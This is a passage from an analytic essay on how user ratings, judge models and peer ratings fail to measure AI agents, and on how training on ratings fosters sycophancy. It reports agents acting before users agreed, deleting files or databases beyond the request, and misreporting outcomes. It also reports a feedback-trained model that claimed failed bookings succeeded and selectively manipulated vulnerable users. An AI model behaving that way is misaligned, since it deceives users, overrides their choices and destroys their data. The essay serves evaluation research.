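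Real people's ratings also depend on more than completion. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) had 776 people each talk to one of seven voice assistants for up to ten minutes and rate it from 1 to 6. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old. Of the 741 people who left comments, 621 complained or suggested an improvement. A language model sorted these comments into overlapping categories. A robotic manner came up in 42.8% of them, failure to carry out the task in 23.7%, slow replies in 23.0% and long-winded answers in 17.2%. One participant wrote that long responses make people "lose focus and forget the task at hand".

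In 284 of the conversations, the participant had a task that required tools, such as booking a flight, and software counted the steps completed. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 61.2% of the steps and GPT-4o-mini-audio 55.7%, a difference well within the noise. Their satisfaction ratings were 4.43 and 3.52, a difference of almost three standard errors. The reason may be an inconsistent voice or language, which came up in 30.9% of the complaints about GPT-4o-mini-audio, against 6.8% of complaints overall. A count of completed steps does not measure this.

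In another comparison that Gan and colleagues highlight, GPT-4o-mini-audio completed 19 percentage points more of the steps than Qwen3-Omni but received a lower satisfaction rating, 3.52 against 3.73. Completing more of the steps brought no visible gain in satisfaction, but the difference in ratings is smaller than its standard error, so it does not show that people preferred Qwen3-Omni.

In the study, step completion and satisfaction had a correlation of 0.87 across the averages for seven models, which recomputing from the published averages confirms. With so few points, the 95% interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.98. Averaging also removes the differences between individual people. For example, the correlation between satisfaction and users' own ratings of how effectively the assistant had helped was 0.78 across the 776 conversations, but 0.96 across the seven models. The 0.87 therefore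 suggests that people tend to prefer assistants that complete more steps, but not that finishing a single task predicts a good rating.

Participants could also see a panel that tracked their progress, and a completed task could earn them a $1 bonus. Both probably made their ratings depend more on completion than they would in everyday use.

### Work handed back to the user

An agent can also get credit for finishing a task when it leaves the last part to the user. In one task from *PersonaCUABench*, the agent had to find a cheap place for a group to stay and share it in the group's chat. It found a listing and looked into messaging, but the user agreed to forward the link herself. The agent acknowledged that it had not sent anything, yet it still received full marks because the checker's code examined only the search criteria. This user had agreed to the arrangement, but another might reasonably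 object to doing part of the task she had delegated.

A similar problem arose in customer service, where assistants had to follow a company's written policy. In one scenario, the policy allowed the assistant to reinstate a customer's service and then required it to close the case. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 16 other models reinstated the service correctly, then transferred the customer to a manager. A check on whether the service was running would pass all 17, although each customer faced an unnecessary second conversation.

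The widest gap was for customers who doubted themselves. Their requests had the highest average task score of any customer type, 78.7 out of 100, but the lowest score for needs, 37.1. These customers wanted the assistant to check a fact they were unsure of against their account or order record. An assistant can complete the request without doing so, which leaves the customer to settle the doubt alone. (The two averages cover somewhat different sets of conversations, so the exact distance between them means little.)

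### Acting before the user agreed

In a travel-planning case, a user asked the assistant to keep a rental car choice provisional. Gemini 3.7 recorded the choice anyway. It got full marks for the task, which required a recorded choice, but none for the user's needs. Kimi K3 asked for confirmation before recording the car and got full marks for both. In another travel case, GPT-6 Luna postponed the choice as the user wanted. It met every user need that was scored but got zero for the task.

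The checker therefore has an incentive to act first and leave the user to object. Li and colleagues found the same conflict on a larger scale. In 11.2% of the runs that lost points, the agent stopped because the user had asked for a draft, a review or the chance to finish the job herself. These 138 stops accounted for 40% of all losses on action tasks. They made up 20.2% of experts' losses but only 3.5% of young adults' losses, so an agent whose clients are mostly cautious professionals would have a lower completion rate because it did what they asked.

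One such task was to hire a freelancer. The simulated user, an older adult, wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent anything. An agent running MiniMax M3 stopped before sending the offer. The checker failed it, but the user rated it 5 out of 5. An agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also stopped, after drafting an $1,800 offer, and clearly stated that it had sent nothing. The same user rated that run 2 because they still wanted the freelancer hired. The three-point gap between such similar results shows how noisy a simulated user's ratings can be.

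Still, the agents that stopped did better overall. Judging by the agent's reply alone, users considered the job done in 62% of the 138 requested stops, compared with 46% of the other failed actions.

### Changes beyond the request

A different kind of fault occurs when an agent does everything the user asked and then exceeds its authority by doing more. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) calls these extra actions overeager. For example, a user makes a harmless request, and the agent also deletes unrelated files, wipes an old backup of login credentials or rewrites settings the user never mentioned. The agent does this even though it is competent and nobody has tricked it.

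To test whether coding agents can infer from a task what they are allowed to do, the study built 500 scenarios and ran them about 7,500 times with four agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. If the prompt states the limits, an agent can simply obey them without inferring anything. Each scenario therefore has two versions, one with the statement of permission and one without it.

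*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that Claude Code's measured rate of overeager actions was 0.0% with the statement of limits and 17.1% without it. The survey treats this as a warning that agents respond to particular wording and fail to work out the limits for themselves. A more practical lesson for clients might be that stating the limits takes one sentence and worked very well in this test. The 17.1% rate does not carry over to ordinary use, because the researchers included only scenarios already shown to provoke and distinguish this behaviour.

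According to the survey, OpenHands, which asks before it continues, took unrequested actions substantially less often than agents that run more freely. But each permission request takes the user's time, and users complain about that too.

*SNARE* (2026) extends the test to 20 combinations of agent software and model, with 500 runs for each. It adjusts the scenarios to draw out overeager behaviour and checks for both known traps and unrequested changes to files. It also cites incidents from 2025 and 2026 in which agents in real use deleted records or wiped databases.

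Not every unrequested change is a fault. A repair in one file may require a matching edit in another, and most users would be annoyed if the agent stopped to ask. The grading rubric in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) makes this distinction by labelling each action as part of the requested work, a necessary consequence of it, an expansion of scope, a destructive shortcut or an unauthorised write. It also has a label for assumptions the agent made silently.

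Under this rubric, an expansion is less serious if the agent asks first or proposes the change without making it. Clearly disclosing the change and explaining how to undo it also helps, but only if the user really can undo it, so telling her afterwards that a database is gone doesn't count. An expansion is more serious if the agent doesn't disclose it, or if the agent makes a long series of small unrequested changes.

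Unwanted changes, such as a second flight booked by mistake, do not affect a completion rate unless the checker looks for them. Even a code-quality rubric applies only to the submitted change, so it can miss damage in another folder or on another system.

### Reports that do not match the work

Users usually learn what an agent did from its final message, so an error there can distort their view of the rest of its work. In one travel task, an older adult did not say which year she meant. The agent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) assumed 2025, and the passenger form failed, but the agent told her in its final reply that it had arranged the checkout.

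Li and colleagues found that the final reply was inconsistent with the outcome in 45% of the runs that lost points on information tasks and 26% of those that lost points on action tasks. On action tasks, the share was 6% for Claude Opus 5.5, 14% for GPT-6 Astra and 39% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Among the 205 action runs that lost points, excluding stops that users had requested, simulated users gave an average rating of 3.47 when the agent's reply misreported the result and 3.13 when it was accurate. The users then learned what had actually changed on the site and rated the same runs again. The averages fell to 2.63 and 2.31, so the gap hardly changed. If the false reports had caused the whole gap, it should have disappeared once users knew the truth. The misreported failures were probably milder to begin with, perhaps because the agent had got further before it failed.

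An agent can also give an inaccurate report when it completes the task. In the customer-service case above, Gemini 3.8 was one of three models that reinstated the service and closed the case as the policy required, but it gave the customer an explanation that nothing in the record supported. The customer had no reason to complain about the outcome, but if she later finds that the explanation was false, she has reason to doubt everything else the agent tells her.

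### Which faults a user can notice

Users can tell when an agent's answer is too long or in the wrong form, when they have to finish the work themselves, and when the agent keeps asking about things they have already said. They can also tell that an agent acted without permission if the action has a visible result, such as a confirmation email for a booking they had wanted to think over. A low rating for any of these problems provides information that a completion rate leaves out.

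Users are much less likely to notice a false explanation, and those who most need the explanation are the least able to check it. A user who wanted a program explained in plain language would have to understand the program to find the mistake. Unrequested changes are even harder to notice. Qu and colleagues intercepted the agents' commands and collected each agent's event log, but a user who asked for a small repair usually tries the program and moves on. If the agent also deleted her backup, she may rate it highly that day and discover the loss months later.

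The complaints about voice assistants are consistent with this. Of the 621 complaints, 266 concerned a robotic manner, 29 concerned incorrect information, and only four concerned unintended or premature actions. The last two faults may have been rare, but a wrong fact is also harder to notice than a flat voice, because the listener needs another source to discover the error. The tasks were also simulated, so a premature purchase cost nobody any money.

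Visible evidence changes ratings considerably. In 800 of the persona runs in *PersonaCUABench*, the agent failed an action task. When simulated users saw only the agent's reply and the open tabs, they believed it had completed the task in 56% of these runs. After they saw what had changed on the site, that share fell to 27%, and their average satisfaction fell from 3.55 to 2.39.

A marketplace could therefore ask for a rating later, or show the user a list of changes before she rates. But the second rating was less fair to agents that had stopped on request. Their average fell from 3.69 to 1.86 once the simulated users saw that nothing on the site had changed. The model playing the user still had the original instruction to want the offer sent or the booking made. A real person who had asked for a draft would presumably remember that when rating the agent.

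## What user ratings miss, and what tuning agents to them does

Agent.ai, a marketplace for AI agents, asks users for a rating right after a run. According to *Reviews And Feedback*, the site's guide for people who build agents, users can give a thumbs up or down and can also add a written comment. At that point, they can judge only from the conversation and what the agent delivered. They rarely see the tool calls, the commands the agent sent to other software, and they can't yet know how well the work will hold up.

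People can rate a conversation well even when the agent fails to do everything the customer asked, as happened in a test of an online shop's agent. A customer, played by a language model, wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to purple, size S, V-neck and polyester. The agent checked who he was, listed the shirts on offer and told him that both changes had gone through. Twelve of its 13 tool calls were correct, but it left one of the pending orders unchanged. The customer left satisfied, and a panel of three people who read the conversation gave it 5.5 out of 7.

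### Satisfaction and success in GAUGE

The T-shirt case comes from *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), an Amazon study of how developers choose between versions of an agent. Developers often have one language model play the customer and a judge model score the conversations. They usually vet the judge by comparing its scores with people's satisfaction ratings. *GAUGE* examines whether satisfaction is a sound standard for vetting the judge.

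The researchers tested 25 agent configurations, built on models from six companies, in about 3,700 conversations about retail orders and airline bookings. A checker decided whether each task had succeeded, mainly from the final state of the shop's or airline's database. They also made 12 versions of one agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and deliberately crippled four of them, for instance by stopping the agent after six steps.

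The panel rated 150 conversations without knowing which agent had taken part or whether the task had succeeded. The researchers counted a rating of 5 or more out of 7 as satisfied. The middle row of the table follows from the other two by subtraction.

| Panel's rating | Conversations | Failed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 40 | 23 (57.5%) |
| Not satisfied | 110 | 63 (57.3%) |
| All | 150 | 86 (57.3%) |

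The panel's satisfaction therefore doesn't help predict whether the task failed. Across all 150 conversations, the rank correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.15. It was −0.13 for perceived helpfulness, −0.12 for respect, −0.17 for willingness to come back and +0.09 for clarity. The five scores rose and fell together, so these results are not five separate confirmations.

A marketplace should not expect the same 57.5% failure rate among its own satisfied users. The sample was stratified, meaning researchers chose it to include set groups of conversations, and failures were more common in it than in the main pool, where 40.2% of tasks failed. The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only 40 satisfied conversations, which gives a 95% interval of about 42% to 71%.

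Many of the failures probably came from the four Sonnet versions, out of 12, that the researchers had broken. One of these stopped after six steps and finished none of its tasks, but the panel gave it an average of 4.6 out of 7. An intact version that finished 68% of its tasks averaged 3.2. The other three broken versions got the three lowest averages, so the panel's scores reflected some of the breakdowns.

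A more serious limit is that the panel members only read transcripts of conversations between an agent and a simulated customer, and were told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics". A real customer would care a lot about whether the right T-shirts arrived. The result is strong evidence that a pleasant conversation can hide a failure, but weaker evidence of how people rate an agent after seeing what they got. In *PersonaCUABench*, simulated users lowered their ratings sharply once they saw the outcome.

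People can misjudge a result even when they see all of it. Bodhwani and colleagues also looked at mathematics tutoring, using people's ratings from an earlier benchmark. Twelve of 31 conversations that scored at least 8 out of 10 were mathematically wrong. In one that scored 10, the student had to count the total passes when 11 players each pass a ball to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out 30 passes per player, which makes 330 in all, but then congratulated the student on an answer of 165.

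### Judges that see the tool calls

The Amazon researchers gave their judge models two roles. One judge played a shopper and saw only the messages a customer would see. The other played an operations supervisor, who also saw the tool calls and the customer's goal and was told to prioritize company policy and solving the problem.

In the main pool, 32.7% of the conversations that satisfied the shopper had failed, compared with 20.0% of those the supervisor accepted. Given one successful and one failed conversation at random, the supervisor would score the successful one higher about 73% of the time, while the shopper would do so 49% of the time, no better than chance.

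Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the evidence each judge could see. That is plausible, but the supervisor also had different instructions, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Access to the tool calls doesn't guarantee a correct judgment either. The supervisor gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7, and 47.6% of the conversations it accepted from the panel's 150 had failed.

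The supervisor was much better at ranking agents than at judging single conversations. Its ranking of the 25 configurations correlated at 0.94 with their ranking by success rate. When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, it preferred the worse one in only 0.9% of pairs. When they differed by less, it preferred the worse one in 31% of pairs (95% interval 12% to 50%). Guessing would give 50%. Developers mostly have to choose between agents whose success rates are this close.

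Some of those errors may come from the measured success rates instead of the judge. Each agent's rate has a standard error of three to six points, so the agent that looks worse may really be better. Combining four judges didn't help, because they tended to get the same pairs wrong. Letting the judge skip a pair when its scores were too close cut the error to 14.8%, but it then ranked fewer than half of the close pairs.

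Judges may also favour agents built on models from their own company. Claude Opus 4.8 generally gave higher scores than GPT-5.5, and the gap between the two judges was 0.75 points wider on the 7-point scale for agents built on Claude models than for the others. Bodhwani and colleagues call this self-preference, though the comparison can't separate Opus scoring Claude agents too high from GPT-5.5 scoring them too low. The effect on the ranking was small, since both judges put the same three GPT configurations on top. But 0.75 points could easily lift an agent above a fixed pass mark, so the researchers advise setting the mark with a judge from another company.

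Their main remedy is to calibrate the judge periodically. A developer runs the expensive check on a representative set of tasks, learns how large a difference in the judge's scores must be to be reliable, and then uses the judge alone within those limits. The developer repeats the check whenever the judge, the simulated customers or the range of candidates changes, and whenever the candidates are nearly equal.

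Correcting the judge's scores by formula did not work. The researchers reweighted the scores by type of customer, which raised the correlation with success from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used to fit the weights. On customer types left out of the fitting, it fell to 0.68. Checking whether the conversation reached its normal end is free, and it caught agents that broke off in the middle of a task, but 96.5% of the failures in the main pool ended normally.

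### Why some studies find a closer link

In Gan and colleagues' voice-assistant study, satisfaction and completed steps had a correlation of 0.87 across the averages for seven models. The Amazon panel's figure is based on single conversations, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other.

In the Amazon data, the shopper judge did no better than chance on single conversations, but its average scores for the 25 configurations have a rank correlation of about 0.84 with their success rates (calculated from the published averages). Averaging leaves mainly the differences between agents, and models that are better at finishing tasks also tend to be better at conversation.

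The shopper judge's average satisfaction score varied widely across six types of simulated customer, from 3.5 to 5.4 out of 7. Agents succeeded equally often with anxious customers and with sceptical ones who haggled, but their satisfaction differed by 1.2 points. An agent's average rating therefore depends partly on who its customers are, and a single rating may depend almost entirely on the customer who gave it.

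This means a marketplace can use an average of several hundred ratings to tell a strong agent from a weak one, even though each rating is poor evidence about the job it describes. The two agents still need similar customers for their averages to be comparable. The average is also less reliable than a judge with access to the tool calls. Even when success rates differed by 10 points or more, the shopper preferred the worse agent in about 10% of pairs.

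How closely ratings track success also depends on whether users can see failures. The progress display in the voice study let participants tell when a step hadn't happened, whereas the Amazon panel had only the agent's word for it. Users will notice if a taxi never comes but may not notice if a database entry never changes, so ratings should track success more closely for taxi bookings than for database updates.

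### What only the user can report

Despite these limits, user ratings are a useful supplement to test results. A checker can confirm that the agent booked the requested hotel, but only the traveller can report whether it suited their mother, who has trouble with stairs. Bodhwani and colleagues likewise treat satisfaction and completion as separate qualities and recommend measuring both.

Ratings are also somewhat correlated with whether users keep using an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared people's first-day ratings of the Meta AI chatbot with whether they were still active in their second week. After controlling for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds of staying, and the same rise in thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds. People may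 keep using an assistant that flatters them, so staying is evidence that they liked it, but not that it served them well.

### Who rates and who stays silent

Chatbot users react to few of the messages they receive. Meta's users could press on a message to add a heart, and about 0.1% of messages received one. Han and colleagues report that the hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often used them to end a conversation warmly. An agent that reconciles invoices has few such conversations, however well it does its job.

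Silence distorts a score when satisfied and dissatisfied users differ in how readily they rate. Let s be the share of users who are satisfied, x the chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating, and y the chance that a dissatisfied one does. The share of positive ratings is then

sx / (sx + (1 − s)y)

Suppose 80% of an agent's users are satisfied. If 2% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, only 44% of the ratings will be positive. If those rates are swapped, 95% will be positive. These numbers are invented, but they show why collecting more ratings doesn't correct the bias. Even with a million users, the score in the first case would stay close to 44%.

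A platform can reduce the problem by getting more people to leave ratings. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied an online labour market that strongly encouraged employers to rate the freelancers they had hired, and 81.8% of employers did. Missing ratings distort the scores much less when so many people respond. But the ratings were still flawed, because almost all of them were excellent.

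### Why scores drift upwards

The share of jobs that received a perfect five stars rose from 33% at the start of that study's records to 85% six years later. The average monthly rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and scores also rose in four other marketplaces for which the researchers could get data.

To check whether the freelancers had simply improved, Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with two other signs of how employers felt. The platform had begun asking employers for a private rating, which neither the freelancer nor future employers would see. Over the same period and for the same jobs, the private ratings fell while the public ones rose. The researchers also trained a model on early reviews to predict stars from the text, then applied it to later reviews. The text had become somewhat warmer, but by their estimate more than half of the rise in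 stars was inflation. Employers who called a freelancer's work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

One reason employers may avoid giving a bad rating is that the freelancer can complain or refuse to cooperate. A decent employer may also not want to damage her prospects. Of the employers who privately said they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. Employers essentially never praised a freelancer privately and gave her a bad public rating.

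This reluctance would explain why scores are high, but not why they rise. They rise because the harm a rating does depends on the ratings other freelancers get. When ratings are spread out, four stars means a good job with a small flaw. Once most freelancers have five, a four looks like a warning, and the freelancer who gets it may lose work. An employer with a minor complaint sees this and gives five. That makes fours rarer and more damaging, so the next such employer is even less likely to give one.

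A change on the platform made it possible to test this explanation. After keeping ratings private for ten months, the platform began publishing them as averages over several employers, so freelancers could not normally tell which employer had given which rating. Ratings started rising at once, while the tone of the written reviews changed little. Fear of retaliation can't easily explain this, since the employers remained hidden. They seem to have been unwilling to harm freelancers. This is a problem for anyone designing a rating system, because the ratings became less honest once they could affect the people being rated.

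Ratings of AI agents may inflate less than ratings of people, because users don't worry about an agent's livelihood. Filippas and colleagues suggest that scores are more spread out for products and restaurants because rating them is less personal. But some agents have a person visibly behind them. On Agent.ai, the builder gets an email whenever a user leaves feedback and can reply to it, so a user who knows this may feel that she is rating somebody's small business.

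If scores do inflate, an agent's lifetime average mixes ratings from stricter and more lenient periods. A newcomer with 4.8 may then be no better than an agent whose 4.6 includes several years of ratings from a stricter period. The labour platform showed a score for the last six months more prominently than the lifetime score, which reduces the problem but also discards much of the evidence.

### How training on ratings rewards agreement

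The faults of ratings described so far affect only the people who read them. When a developer uses ratings to train a model, those faults also affect the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual training procedure. The model writes responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

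Users never see most of the responses that the model writes in training, so a developer first trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict how they would react. Suppose a user says that a contract expires on Friday when it expires on Thursday, and that a polite correction gets a thumbs-up 50% of the time while agreeing gets one 60% of the time, because most users don't check. The reward model learns to score agreement slightly higher. Training then raises the probability of agreeing each time a similar case comes up.

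A small preference among users can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. The users in this example never asked for flattery, and half of them were happy to be corrected. Accuracy affects the outcome only if users can recognise it or another reward signal measures it.

Han and colleagues tried this on real users. They trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart, counting every message without one as a negative example. They combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight the hearts reward got. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from Meta AI's users.

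| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model had learned to say goodbye, because users often add a heart as they leave. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to have one. With the highest weight, the model sometimes ended conversations before the user had finished, and in one example it said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also ended about half as many responses with a question. The helpfulness score comes from another model trained on experts' preferences, so the 16% is only an estimate. The 28% rise in hearts took them from about 0.1% of messages to 0.128%.

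Two faults in the reward model itself are more worrying for agents. It was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people rarely like being refused. An agent trained on this signal alone would have little reason to refuse to give a refund that company policy forbids.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had the same problem on a much larger scale. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the old version the next day.

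The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably contributed, but because OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time, nobody outside the company can say how much. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

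OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the automated ones had good results. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. These results were unsurprisingly good too, because a model trained to earn thumbs-up will usually earn more of them. Counting them can't show how the model earned them.

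Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it on the strength of favourable numbers. It later said that it would treat such faults as reasons to block a release even when user tests look good, and that it would add tests for sycophancy.

User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI monitored in the two days after the release, when it concluded that something was wrong. The company still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong. Having an engineer read and investigate a complaint does not carry the same risk as using it directly in training.

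### Lying about what the user cannot see

Anyone who read GPT-4o's answers with some detachment could see their fault. An agent that acts through tools can also earn a good rating by misreporting what it did. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how training could produce such misreporting. The researchers repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

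In one setting, a user asked for a booking and the booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the tool calls and tended to give a bad rating when the agent admitted the error. After training, the agent often claimed the booking had succeeded. In other cases, it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether she really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The agent no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect. The researchers also tried mixing in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the settings where they tried it.

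The result was different in a setting modelled on therapy, where most simulated users gave bad ratings to harmful advice but a few were easily led and rewarded it. Even when these made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while it treated everyone else properly. This would hardly change the average rating, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect it.

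The experiments are now old, the model was tiny by current standards, and all the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic. But the booking case requires only that users dislike bad news and can't see the tool call, and both conditions are common in ordinary use. The study is good evidence that ratings can teach an agent to lie under these conditions, though it doesn't show how often current agents do so.

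### How much of the flattery comes from ratings

Leaving ratings out of training probably wouldn't get rid of flattery, because the problem seems to start earlier. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined three families of open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. The models learn to predict text in the first stage and to imitate good answers in the second. They learn from comparisons between preferred and rejected answers only in the third.

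The researchers measured sycophancy by testing how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects, how often it adopts the user's opinions, and how readily it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. After the second stage, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after the third. Learning from comparisons raised the score in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the others.

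These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and they learned from prepared sets of comparisons rather than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from live users, so the results don't show that the signal OpenAI added to GPT-4o was harmless. They do suggest that a model may already have the habit before the rating stage, so developers also need to check the example answers they choose for the second stage.

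The size of such effects depends on the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) audits *SycEval*, the source of the test with objecting users. The audit cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. It also warns that the judge models used for scoring have usually not been compared with human judgement.

Ratings can encourage flattery even if nobody trains on them, because an operator can change an agent's manner by rewriting its system prompt. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used system prompts to make four assistants from GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no special instructions, the "objective" one was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, and one strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers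 to factual questions, the objective assistant was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

The researchers then assigned people to the assistants at random. In one study, 200 participants discussed three contested policies, such as a four-day working week. In the other, 198 participants got advice on two emails they had written. People rated the objective assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the baseline. The quality of the finished emails did not differ measurably.

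However, people did not rate either sycophantic assistant significantly higher than the baseline, which already agreed with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. They seem to have penalised disagreement without giving extra credit for praise. They also had little chance to notice differences in accuracy, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on other questions. If an assistant agreed with a user who had a tax deadline wrong, the user might well rate it lower after being fined.

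An operator who watches only the ratings would still draw the wrong conclusion from these results. Deleting the instruction to be objective would immediately make users happier, but the operator would not see from the ratings that the assistant's error rate under pressure had risen from about one in five to two in five.

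## How agents rate one another

Users judge an agent by its messages and what it delivers. Another agent that buys its work can also record how long each call took, which calls failed and how much text came back, and base a rating on those records. Cairn, a service that Chard and colleagues built at the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory, collects such ratings and shows them to any agent that requests them.

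Many agents already keep notes on what has worked for them, but each has to find out for itself that a service is slow, abandoned or out of date. Chard and colleagues argue that agents should pool these observations, because a server that is slow for one caller is usually slow for the next. Notes about an agent's own task are less useful to others. Cairn therefore covers data sources and software tools as well as agents, and it handles ratings of all three the same way.

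### One rating, step by step

Chard and colleagues give the example of an agent assembling a dataset of possible superconductors. It needs a public materials database, a source of information about preprints, a unit converter and somewhere to run code. It may never have used any of them, but other agents probably have.

The agent first checks what others have reported about the materials database. It gets back a score and a confidence value, which measures how much evidence supports the score. It can also read the individual ratings and the reasons for them. If nobody has rated the database, the score is in the middle of the scale and the confidence is zero. Two agents may reach the same service through slightly different addresses, so Cairn ignores details that don't affect how the service behaves, such as record numbers and sort order, and files both agents' ratings under one entry.

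An agent that doesn't know which tool to use can describe its task, and Cairn compares the description with the reasons earlier raters wrote. The researchers tested this search with 894 tasks from past ratings and 218 tools and data sources. The tool or source the agent had actually used ranked first in 36% of searches and in the top five in 65%.

The search ranked entries with mostly negative ratings in the top five in only 34% of cases, compared with 72% for other entries, because complaints resemble a description of the task less closely than success stories do. An agent that finds no warning in the search results should therefore still look up a service by name before using it.

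The agent then uses the database. Cairn supplies a hook for Claude Code, a small program that Claude Code runs automatically after each call. The hook covers web searches, tools and services connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside software.

After the call, the hook sends the request and an excerpt of the result to a small judge model, so the agent doesn't have to stop and write a review. The judge uses a written rubric to score the interaction from 1.0 for flawless to 0.0 for harmful. It also sets a weight for the strength of the evidence, 1.0 if the agent used the service and 0.5 if it only inspected it.

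The rating can include a written reason, a description of the task, a list of faults and any measurements. It can also include separate scores for seven dimensions: accuracy, latency, cost, reliability, safety, token efficiency and context efficiency. Token efficiency measures how many tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, the job used. Context efficiency measures how much of the model's limited working space the tool took up. A higher score is better on every dimension, so a score of 0.9 for latency, the delay before a reply, means the service was fast. The rater is supposed to back up an efficiency score with a number, such as 18,000 tokens where about 10,000 would be normal.

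Finally, another program checks that the rating is valid and sends it to Cairn, usually in a batch with others. Cairn adds the rating to a log that it never overwrites, so its operators can later recompute every score with a different formula. Anyone can read the scores, but only agents with a key can submit ratings.

The evidence weight records whether the agent used the service, but not whether anyone verified the answer. If the materials database returns a neat reply with the wrong temperature for a superconductor, the judge may find the number plausible and give it a high accuracy score at full weight. The records that Chishti and colleagues propose avoid this problem by storing how strict the check was.

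### What a peer can and cannot see

*ratemyagent*, a tool for testing MCP servers and the agents that call them, illustrates the faults that matter between programs. Its PyPI page lists heavy load, slow dependencies, rate limits, server errors, malformed replies and dropped connections. The tool also tests whether an agent repeats an action when it never receives a reply.

Suppose an agent orders a spare part for a repair shop, the confirmation gets lost, and the agent orders again. The supplier's agent receives two identical orders within seconds. The shop's owner sees only one message that the part is on its way, and doesn't learn about the second order until the invoice arrives.

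| What went wrong | What the user sees | What a peer agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Slow work | The total wait | The delay on each of its calls |
| Failed calls and retries | Usually nothing | The errors and the repeated requests |
| Far too much text | A long answer, or a high bill later | The tokens that each reply used |
| An action done twice | Often nothing until later | Both requests, if it received them |
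| The wrong tone or level of detail | The problem itself | Only a guess at what the user would like |
| A wish that the user never stated | The problem itself | Nothing |

A peer also has only a log of the requests and replies it exchanged with the other agent. It normally can't see that agent's prompt, its internal log or what it did elsewhere. The agent that deleted a user's backup in an earlier example could still have answered all of a peer's requests promptly and correctly.

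The peer also doesn't know what the person originally wanted. Suppose the traveller's agent pays a second agent to search for hotels but doesn't mention that her mother has trouble with stairs. The second agent quickly returns a cheap hotel without a lift. It did what its client asked and deserves a good peer rating, but the traveller has good reason to give her own agent a bad one.

If the first agent had mentioned the stairs and the search agent had ignored them, the traveller would have been just as unhappy, and her rating would still have gone to the agent she talked to. Only the peer rating could have shown that the search agent was at fault. In a job that involves several agents, user and peer ratings therefore work best together, with a record of what each agent asked the others to do.

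### The Moltbook field study

Chard and colleagues tried their rating method on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the site gained more than 1.5 million registered agents and 100,000 messages in less than a week. That is about one message for every 15 agents, so most had probably posted nothing.

The researchers selected three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored the comments against a rubric, which produced 14,966 ratings. Each rating had half weight.

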